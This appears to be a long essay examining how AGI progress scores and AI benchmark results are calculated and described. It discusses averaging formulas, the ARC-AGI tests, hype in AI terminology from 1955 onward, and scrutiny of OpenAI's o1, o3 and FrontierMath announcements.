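If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0 to 3 points, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The ordinary average would change little even though GPT-5 had gained an ability it completely lacked, while the geometric mean would make a small improvement look like half the progress needed to reach AGI.

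Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in a family of averages:

average of order *p* = (mean of all the results after raising each to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weaknesses even more. Fourati computes the average for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean height of the resulting curve. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, although the published points add up to 57.)

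When a result is zero and *p* is negative, the formula requires dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶. In a geometric mean of ten results, each replaced zero contributes a factor of about 0.25, the tenth root of a millionth. As a result, Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, while the text says that it collapses to near zero. The value depends heavily on the floor. With the ten results in the table above, a floor of a millionth of full marks produces about 15%, and a floor of one hundredth produces 39%. Taken literally, Fourati's formula puts the floor on a scale from 0 to 100, which would produce about 10%.

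The final score of 24% is more robust, since using real zeros would lower it only to about 22%. But half of the range, from −1 to 0, would then contribute nothing to the score. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score about 36%, compared with 90% on the ordinary average. The lower score makes more sense if the missing ability is essential to what one wants from AGI, and the higher one if people can work around its absence. The mathematics doesn't determine which is true of long-term memory.

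Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 as support for the measure. They were about 10% or 18%, depending on the version of the model, and so closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the designers of a puzzle test can raise or lower everyone's percentage by choosing easier or harder puzzles. Fourati also applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 24% to judge how close each model is to AGI, because the tests are different and none of the 17 checks whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next.

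*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses levels instead of a combined percentage. To reach a level, a system's worst result in each family of abilities must pass the threshold for that family. GPT-5 would fail any level that required some long-term memory storage, however good it was at mathematics.

### Counting actions instead of answers

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so testing for it requires measuring how much experience a system needs to master tasks it was not prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

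The foundation's benchmarks have come closer to this definition over time. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first and about 300 seconds in the second, where a puzzle may combine several rules. Both benchmarks count correct answers, so they measure efficiency only in that the solver has few examples to learn from.

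ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and receives no instructions. Even the goal is something the player has to discover. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

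If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 100% on that level, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, because early ones are easy and a player may pass them by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system can also earn a limited bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline, which can offset a slower level in the same game.

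*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio heavily penalizes exploration. Computation between actions does not affect the score, so a system that calculates for an hour before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. The benchmark therefore measures how much a system learns from each action, which is only one part of efficiency. The foundation reports the cost of each run separately.

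The human baseline also reflects successful players rather than people in general. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle number as the baseline, so people who failed do not affect it. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of the ten completed it, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. A system that scores 100% is about as efficient as a typical successful player, and may perform much better than a typical person.

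AI systems have mastered each version faster than the one before:

| Version | Introduced | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024), 98.5% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 89.2% (June 2026), 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at release) | 30.2% (July 2026), 99.95% (September 2026) |

The results up to 2025 come from the foundation's public competitions, and the others from ARC Prize's published list of results for AI companies' models. The two kinds of results are not strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain such a large acceleration. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, until reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 arrived. ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for less than six months. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% in the foundation's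 standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%.

None of these percentages measures the distance to AGI. The foundation designs each version around what current systems cannot do, and describes the gap it wants to measure as "definitionally a moving target". When it moved from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, the best score dropped to 0.5%, although no system had become worse. A score near 100% shows that systems have closed the gap that version was designed to measure, but it cannot be used to predict whether the designers will find another.

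Chollet's definition also requires testers to know how well a system's training prepared it for a test, and AI companies rarely disclose enough to show this. The foundation believes that leading models were trained on many puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to the colours that ARC uses, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A model trained on enough similar puzzles can solve a new one without learning efficiently.

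For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them different from the public ones. An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows why. Researchers built a harness with three public games in mind, then tried it on others. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The strategies people had built into the harness suited some games and were useless in others, so a high score on familiar games would have been little evidence of how well the model could play new ones.

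A low score can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, but it could evidently learn some new games much better than one would expect from that score. OpenAI reported that the model's Sol version, in the company's own harness, had completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. The company also tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores by changing two settings.

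### Do the same abilities go together in machines?

People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. As a result, a single statistical component, called the "general factor" of intelligence, usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of cognitive tests. It describes how abilities vary together, not how high they are.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in language models, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. For 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one component accounted for 90% of the variation. That figure is partly due to developers building each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models do better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the component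 still accounted for 77%, well above the usual human range.

The evidence for a strong general factor is good, but the evidence that it is weakening (the "fall" in the title) is only suggestive. The component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as laboratories began to pursue different methods. The share was lower still among later models, at 64%, but that figure comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for a statistical test. The tests that Krakauer could run did not confirm a second factor.

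Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that improving some of a model's abilities weakens others. But the subtraction itself makes a negative average almost unavoidable. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so one can be high only if others are low. The correlations between these remainders then average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

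Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, correlated with scores on HumanEval, a programming test, while scores on MATH, which contains competition problems, correlated with scores on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Hendrycks and colleagues would count both GSM8K and MATH as mathematics. With so few models, this is only a hint that human categories may not best describe machines.

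All five benchmarks consist of text problems, and none tests hearing or lasting memory, so Krakauer's general factor may not extend to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. A high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even within the same series. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which test skill with puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to learn new games.

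Krakauer argues that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. Few people use the term that way, with good reason, because the correlations don't measure how capable the systems are. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor if the best of them were slightly better than the rest at every task. Systems that outperformed every human at every task could still have no general factor, if doing better than the other systems at one task didn't predict doing better at another.

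The weights matter less when abilities are correlated. If all ten abilities rose and fell together, almost any weights would rank systems in the same order. GPT-5's profile is uneven, so the weights change its total. Counting memory storage twice would lower it from 57% to 52%, and counting mathematics twice would raise it to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

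The weights within each ability are not equal, either. Recognising speech is worth 4 points, deduction 2, and planning 1, the same as reading speed. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's result for auditory processing would fall from 60% to 33% if the five parts of that ability counted equally. The psychological theory identifies abilities that vary together in people, but it does not determine how many points each should be worth in a machine's score.

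Equal weights are still a reasonable convention for comparing systems over time, provided that nobody changes them after seeing the results. But they do not justify the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the ones it already had. Statisticians also have to choose weights for price indices, and they base them on what households buy. Intelligence in general offers no comparable basis for choosing weights, but a particular use can. For example, a hospital choosing a system to follow patients for months would give a large weight to long-term memory and none to musical judgement.

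## How does an ambiguous word make a test result sound larger than it is?

Most people who hear that a model "can reason" never see the score behind the claim or the rule for calculating it, so they give the word its usual meaning. We expect a person who can reason to cope with a change of wording, notice a contradiction and explain a conclusion, but the developer may not have tested the model for any of these abilities.

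### How the meaning shifts

Suppose the laboratory whose model solved 80 of 100 new mathematics problems announces that the model "can reason". In its technical report, the word means reaching correct answers to problems with several steps. A head teacher reads the announcement, takes the word in its everyday sense and buys the model to judge how well pupils argue in their essays. The judgements are poor, and the school complains. The laboratory replies that it meant "reason" in the sense given in its technical report. That is true, but the laboratory made the sale because the head teacher took the announcement in the everyday sense.

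LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning, but can then claim to have meant only the technical one. Glosslighting is a form of strategic polysemy, the use of a word with several related meanings so that different audiences understand it differently. Most polysemy is innocent, as when "paper" means either a material or an article. In the head teacher's case, the laboratory benefits from the broad meaning but is accountable only for the narrow one, because it never said that the model could judge essays.

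"Introspection" is one of their examples. In one technical usage, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even with the first model's training data. Engineers can check this without deciding whether a model has an inner life, which most people would take the word to imply. Headlines usually include such words without the definitions, much as the title of Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought paper included "reasoning" without their caveat.

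LaCroix and colleagues say that "strategic" refers to the foreseeable effects of ambiguous language and the incentives that reward it, so a speaker who sincerely means the narrow sense and intends no deception can still take part. This fits awkwardly with an earlier passage of their paper, which defines strategic polysemy by a speaker's intention to communicate distinct senses. The looser definition describes companies better, because an engineer may write the definition, a press officer the announcement and a journalist the headline. It also makes the accusation harder to prove, because a critic has to show that people were likely to misunderstand and that someone stood to gain from it.

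An ambiguous word can make a result sound larger than it is even when nobody acts in bad faith. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a system in an American city that translates text messages to 911, the emergency number. Its publicity advertised 55 languages and told residents that they could write "in their native language". In September 2025, Court and Downing visited the call centre with two colleagues, who tried the system in Arabic and Nepali. It was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The system supports both languages in the sense that it accepts some form of each, but a resident in an emergency needs it to accept the form that people actually write.

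The visit was a brief trial that produced no error rates, but the mismatch is clear without them. The call centre's staff had received no evaluation data from their supplier, and they readily invited the visitors in. They too seem to have heard the word in its broad sense.

### The motte and the bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a similar manoeuvre in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named it the motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise the name. The castle's owners live in the bailey, which is pleasant but hard to defend, and retreat to the motte, a dank but secure stone tower, whenever attackers come. In an argument, someone makes an exciting claim (the bailey), retreats to a duller one that they can defend (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the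 exciting claim when the challenge has passed.

Shackel's main example is the philosopher Michel Foucault, who made striking claims about truth and power but defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces the word with that definition throughout a passage, the claims become ordinary remarks about institutions.

The same substitution works on OpenAI's statement that its training method improved o1's "ability to reason". The statement is trivial if "reason" means "write text before answering", but still impressive if it means "solve competition mathematics problems". The comparison with Shackel's cases is imperfect because his motte contains a trivial truth, while the narrow claim about a model is often substantial. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became far better at competition mathematics during training, whether or not we call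 that reasoning. Such a result can be important and still fall far short of supporting the broad claim.

In a later post on Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of propositions, and that people can defend one without changing the meaning of any word. He uses "Troll's Truism" for an ambiguous statement whose trivially true reading makes an exciting but false reading seem credible. "Our model can reason" is closer to a Troll's Truism.

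The distinction affects who deserves criticism. If a researcher publishes a modest definition and a journalist writes an extravagant headline, neither has committed a fallacy, because no single argument contains both meanings. But if a company publishes both the technical report and the advertisement, critics can fairly ask which meaning it stands by. LaCroix and colleagues are stricter, and hold researchers responsible for predictable misunderstandings even if they add a footnote or put the word in quotation marks.

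### Promises and predictions, 1955 to 1973

In early 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer seminar. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison, a director at the foundation, was unsure whether it would pay for such a visionary project. That August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in their funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. LaCroix and colleagues describe the term as a provocative label that McCarthy chose to attract attention and funding, and to set his approach apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

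The proposal is more careful than its title. McCarthy and colleagues present as a "conjecture" the idea that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they admit that one of their ideas about language "has never been very precisely formulated". The boldest part is the schedule, under which they expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement. Someone who heard only the name would have missed "conjecture" and "in principle", and might have relied on fiction to imagine what the project involved. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had introduced the word "robot" in 1920, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such stories shape what the public imagines.

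In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The headline included the phrase "Learns by Doing". In the demonstration, the perceptron learned over about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

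"Learning" here meant only that a rule adjusted a perceptron's weights after a wrong answer. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. A single unit of this kind cannot even learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. To answer "yes" when either input is on alone, each weight, *w*₁ and *w*₂, must exceed *t*, so their sum exceeds 2*t*. To answer "no" when both inputs are off, *t* must be at least 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ also exceeds *t*, and the unit wrongly answers "yes" when both are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this sort in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

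Networks with several layers do not have that limit, and later networks based on the perceptron can now talk, see and write, so the 1958 forecast was partly right. But sorting marked cards was no evidence for the forecast, and anyone who believed it at the time was relying on the Navy's expectation and the word "learns".

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, expected a computer to become world chess champion and to prove an important new theorem within ten years, according to *The Lighthill Report 1973*, a short history of the period. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". A computer beat the chess champion thirty years after his deadline, and by 2026, almost sixty years after it, AI models had helped to prove important new theorems. The third prediction had not come true by its 1980 deadline and still has not.

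Simon was badly wrong about the dates, but he worded his predictions clearly enough for people to see it. Mitchell also quotes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. This prediction has a date too, but it isn't testable because people disagree about what counts as passing the human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence, could call it roughly correct, while someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter could call it false.

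According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding on funding requests. It turned to James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) gave a layperson's view after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the brain, but thought little of the work meant to connect them, and judged that the field had not had the impact its researchers had promised. *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

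Lighthill's use of "robot" was also ambiguous. McCarthy complained that Lighthill applied the word to any program or device that neither served an application nor modelled the brain. A program that proved theorems could count as a robot in that sense, so a reader might blame it for the clumsiness of mechanical arms.

### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott (1976), an AI researcher, made the best-known attack on the field's vocabulary in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He objected to "wishful mnemonics", which are names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes those parts will do. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question. He says the researcher should instead call it G0034 and then try to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding.

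Imagine a program that answers questions about where things are. Its parts are called UNDERSTAND, REMEMBER and EXPLAIN. When a user types "Where are the keys?", the program understands the question, remembers the place and explains its answer. Now call the parts G0034, G0035 and G0036:

| Original name | New name | What the part does |
|---|---|---|
| UNDERSTAND | G0034 | Searches the question for a word on a list of objects |
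| REMEMBER | G0035 | Fetches the place stored next to that word |
| EXPLAIN | G0036 | Inserts the place into a ready-made sentence |

The program runs exactly as before, but anyone would now test it before saying that it understands questions. One test is to type "Where are the keys not?" The program gives the same answer as it gave to the original question.

Simon had helped to write the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current position with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce that difference. McDermott, quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, says the name caused "needless excitement" and proposes "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. His name describes the procedure quite well and is less likely to make people expect the program to solve their problems.

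Mitchell extends the criticism to the names of benchmarks. By 2021 the best systems had outscored people, typically paid online workers, on tests such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and General Language Understanding Evaluation. One headline announced that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". In the first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, another of these tests, every answer was a stretch of text in a passage supplied with the question. Finding that stretch is part of reading, but a person who reads well can also tell when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

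Some current software still uses the kind of name McDermott discussed. LaCroix and colleagues mention a setting for Alibaba's Qwen3 models called "enable_thinking", which makes a model write a longer text before it answers. Even words for failure can make a system sound more capable than it is, since "struggles" implies that the system is trying. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far a text treats things as human, contrasts "the model's performance is poor" with "the model struggles with" a task.

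Emily Bender and Nanna Inie revived McDermott's phrase in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* and called for more accurate wording even in everyday use. But literal descriptions can also be wrong. LaCroix and colleagues list "output divergence from training distribution" as a literal replacement for "hallucination", but they also explain in the same paper that a model that invents a citation is producing a statistically likely sequence given its training distribution. An invented citation can hardly both diverge from the training distribution and be likely under it. "Invented citation" is clearer than "hallucination" or the proposed replacement, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how the error arises.

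### How promises become requirements

McDermott's advice did not change the field's habits much. The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about future technology affect what people do now, helps to explain why. In his 1993 book *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described a cycle that begins when someone promises that a technology will do something useful. Others find the promise plausible, and it attracts money, staff and partners. They write it into research programmes and company plans, where it becomes a requirement. Researchers then have to show progress towards it, and competitors have to match it or explain why they aren't trying.

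Moore's law is an example of a forecast that came true partly because so many people organised their work around it. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers later built the forecast into their shared plans, and a firm that fell behind the schedule risked losing its customers.

In the early 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project promised a new kind of computer with ambitious AI abilities. The United States and Britain felt they had to respond. The United States launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain resumed large-scale AI funding less than ten years after the Lighthill report. By the end of the decade, Mitchell writes, the Japanese and American programmes had run into trouble because their systems could not adapt to new situations.

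In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente describe expectations as "generative" because they guide research, make it legitimate and attract investment. People who doubt a promise may therefore still have to act on it. Borup and colleagues also discuss why the people who do the research, who know how uncertain it is, are often less confident than those further away.

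An ambiguous word helps at the start of this cycle because people who want different things can support the same promise. LaCroix and colleagues note that a term may suggest a new idea to an academic reviewer, a distinctive product to a buyer and rapid growth to an investor. Once the promise becomes a requirement, someone has to measure progress, and a benchmark gives the word a narrow meaning. Researchers then work on the benchmark while investors still expect the broader ability. This account is plausible, but LaCroix and colleagues support it with examples and do not estimate how much money a word attracts.

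A label can also become a disadvantage. In 1984 McDermott warned that if funding collapsed, everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. On finishing a doctorate in 1990, Mitchell was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

### When is the accusation fair?

Physicists took "force" and "work" from everyday language, and few people accuse them of hype. In physics, someone who carries a suitcase along a level platform does no work on it, but porters don't lose wages because of that definition. LaCroix and colleagues agree that a borrowed word can help a science. Computer scientists took "reward" from psychology for reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists later used the resulting algorithms to explain how dopamine neurons behave. Darwin's "fitness" and "competition", however, had terrible effects once people applied them to society.

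LaCroix and colleagues think that AI's metaphors caused less trouble until the 1990s because they circulated mainly among experts, but the newspaper coverage of the perceptron is a counterexample. The important questions are whether people outside the field are likely to act on a word's ordinary meaning, and whether the speaker makes that more likely. One can compare what an organisation tells customers, investors and other researchers. The organisation is probably using the word innocently if it defines it wherever it uses it. The accusation that it is misleading people is stronger if it defines the word only after criticism, or if it corrects unflattering misunderstandings but not flattering ones. Surveys can show what readers understood.

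The word may also be accurate in its ordinary sense. McDermott said that the researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent", which leaves open the possibility that the word fits. In 2021 Mitchell objected to the word "learning" because machines often could not use what they had learned in a new context. Models have since mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so that objection is now much weaker. It still has some force if "learning" includes remembering next week what one found out today, which GPT-5 could not do in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. A tester can settle whether a word fits by listing what an ordinary listener would expect of a system described that way and checking each item. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends describing specific capacities, since a system may have only some of those that a word suggests.

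Many speakers believe what they say. McDermott thought that a researcher who used wishful names would mislead himself most of all, though he also wrote that most AI workers were responsible people and that other fields had equally bad faults. Sincerity is a defence against the charge of lying, but it isn't evidence that a system can do what the speaker says. An observer can judge sincerity by looking at what the speaker does when the broad meaning would harm the speaker's interests. A company that tells customers that its model makes its own decisions, and then tells a court that the model is only a tool, probably doesn't believe one of those statements.

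Critics also change their definitions. Once a program can do something that seemed to require intelligence, they decide that the task never required it. People now call this habit the "AI effect", and the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. McDermott himself objected to it in 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, when he wrote in the New York Times that denying that the machine thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

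Some changes of definition are reasonable. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else. People who had treated chess as a sign of broad intelligence were right to stop, because they had learned how the machine worked and how little else it could do.

A critic who only wants to avoid conceding the point usually has no such fact. As with companies, it helps to check the dates of statements. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that logical reasoning means using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Someone who accepted that definition then but rejects it after the proofs of 2026 needs an argument against it that would have been just as good before the proofs.

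## What did announcements from 2024 to early 2026 claim, and what had been measured?

Between September 2024 and April 2026, OpenAI launched o1, o3 and GPT-5 with claims about expert-level ability. One of its executives also credited GPT-5 with solving open mathematical problems, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public. Other people have since checked all five announcements, and some have held up much better than others.

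### o1 and "PhD-level accuracy"

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI tested o1 on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, and recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions. These experts scored just under 70%, according to a Nature report quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. With one answer per question, o1 scored 77.3%, or about 15 more correct answers than the experts.

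That average combines o1's scores of 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject, so readers of the announcement could not tell whether o1 had outscored chemists in chemistry. OpenAI also did not say how many experts took part, how it chose them, or whether they answered questions outside their own fields. These details affect the baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web.

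OpenAI warned readers not to conclude that o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects". It claimed only that o1 was better at some problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve. Fast Company Middle East's headline, *OpenAI’s new o1 models push AI to PhD-level intelligence*, omitted the warning and presented accuracy on a test as a general trait.

OpenAI released o1-preview that day, but *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* pointed out that the public still could not use o1, which had the best scores. The preview also beat the experts on GPQA, with 73.3%, but it was much weaker than o1 in math and programming. It solved 44.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try, compared with o1's 74.4%, and ranked in the 62nd percentile of human competitors in programming contests, compared with o1's 89th. OpenAI published both sets of scores in an appendix.

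OpenAI also disclosed how much some results depended on repeated attempts. A version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold.

METR tested o1-preview on tasks that involved working autonomously or doing AI research. It found no improvement over the best public model it had already tested, though it could not rule out that o1-preview was capable of more. The claim about GPQA held up, and later models scored much higher. GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3%, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the benchmark "clearly saturated" in *RIP classic benchmarks*.

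### o3 and the price of a score

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 together with the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested it on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the result "a genuine breakthrough" and credits o3 with adapting to tasks it had never encountered. The same post argues that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

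The foundation ran o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computation:

| | Less computation | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The second run used about 172 times as much computation and solved about 12 more puzzles. By the foundation's later price estimates, each of those extra puzzles cost about $38,000. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle. It published these costs with the scores and said that any result would now have to include efficiency.

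OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which is a legitimate use of a training set and which the foundation disclosed at the outset. But the foundation had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it did not know how much the training had contributed. It also mentioned that a large combination of programs from its own competition, which used little computing power, could score 81% on another private set. People had written those programs for these puzzles, whereas o3 was a general language model, but their success shows that a high score did not require general ability.

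OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the company confirmed that this was a different model, with less computation per question, no direct training on the puzzles, and adjustments for chat. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. It scored below 3% on the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

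People who had expected to use the model from December therefore got a considerably weaker one. OpenAI also found that on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people, the released o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%) but gave false answers about twice as often (33% against 16%).

The December scores were real, and the foundation was right that they marked a change. It had warned that the new abilities would soon become much cheaper. By mid-2026, ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation.

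### Who paid for the mathematics test?

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the day of the announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

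Epoch then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as an independent check. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

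Access to the solutions does not show that OpenAI used them. Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test with the 50 reserved problems. Until then, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report of its score on a test that OpenAI owned.

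Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's published results in December had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the gap did not prove that OpenAI had lied. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or different problems. The older version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the newer one 290. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of only about 3 points. The released model also differed from the one tested in December, so Epoch's result can't show what the December model would have scored under Epoch's conditions.

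Encouraged by the 25% score, Glazer expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, and win an easy gold medal, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The smaller o3-mini later scored 32% on FrontierMath with the help of code, but was nowhere near winning gold at the olympiad. FrontierMath requires final answers that a computer can check, while the olympiad requires written proofs, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Still, the forecast was not absurd, since another OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard before the end of 2025.

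### GPT-5, an expert "in anything"

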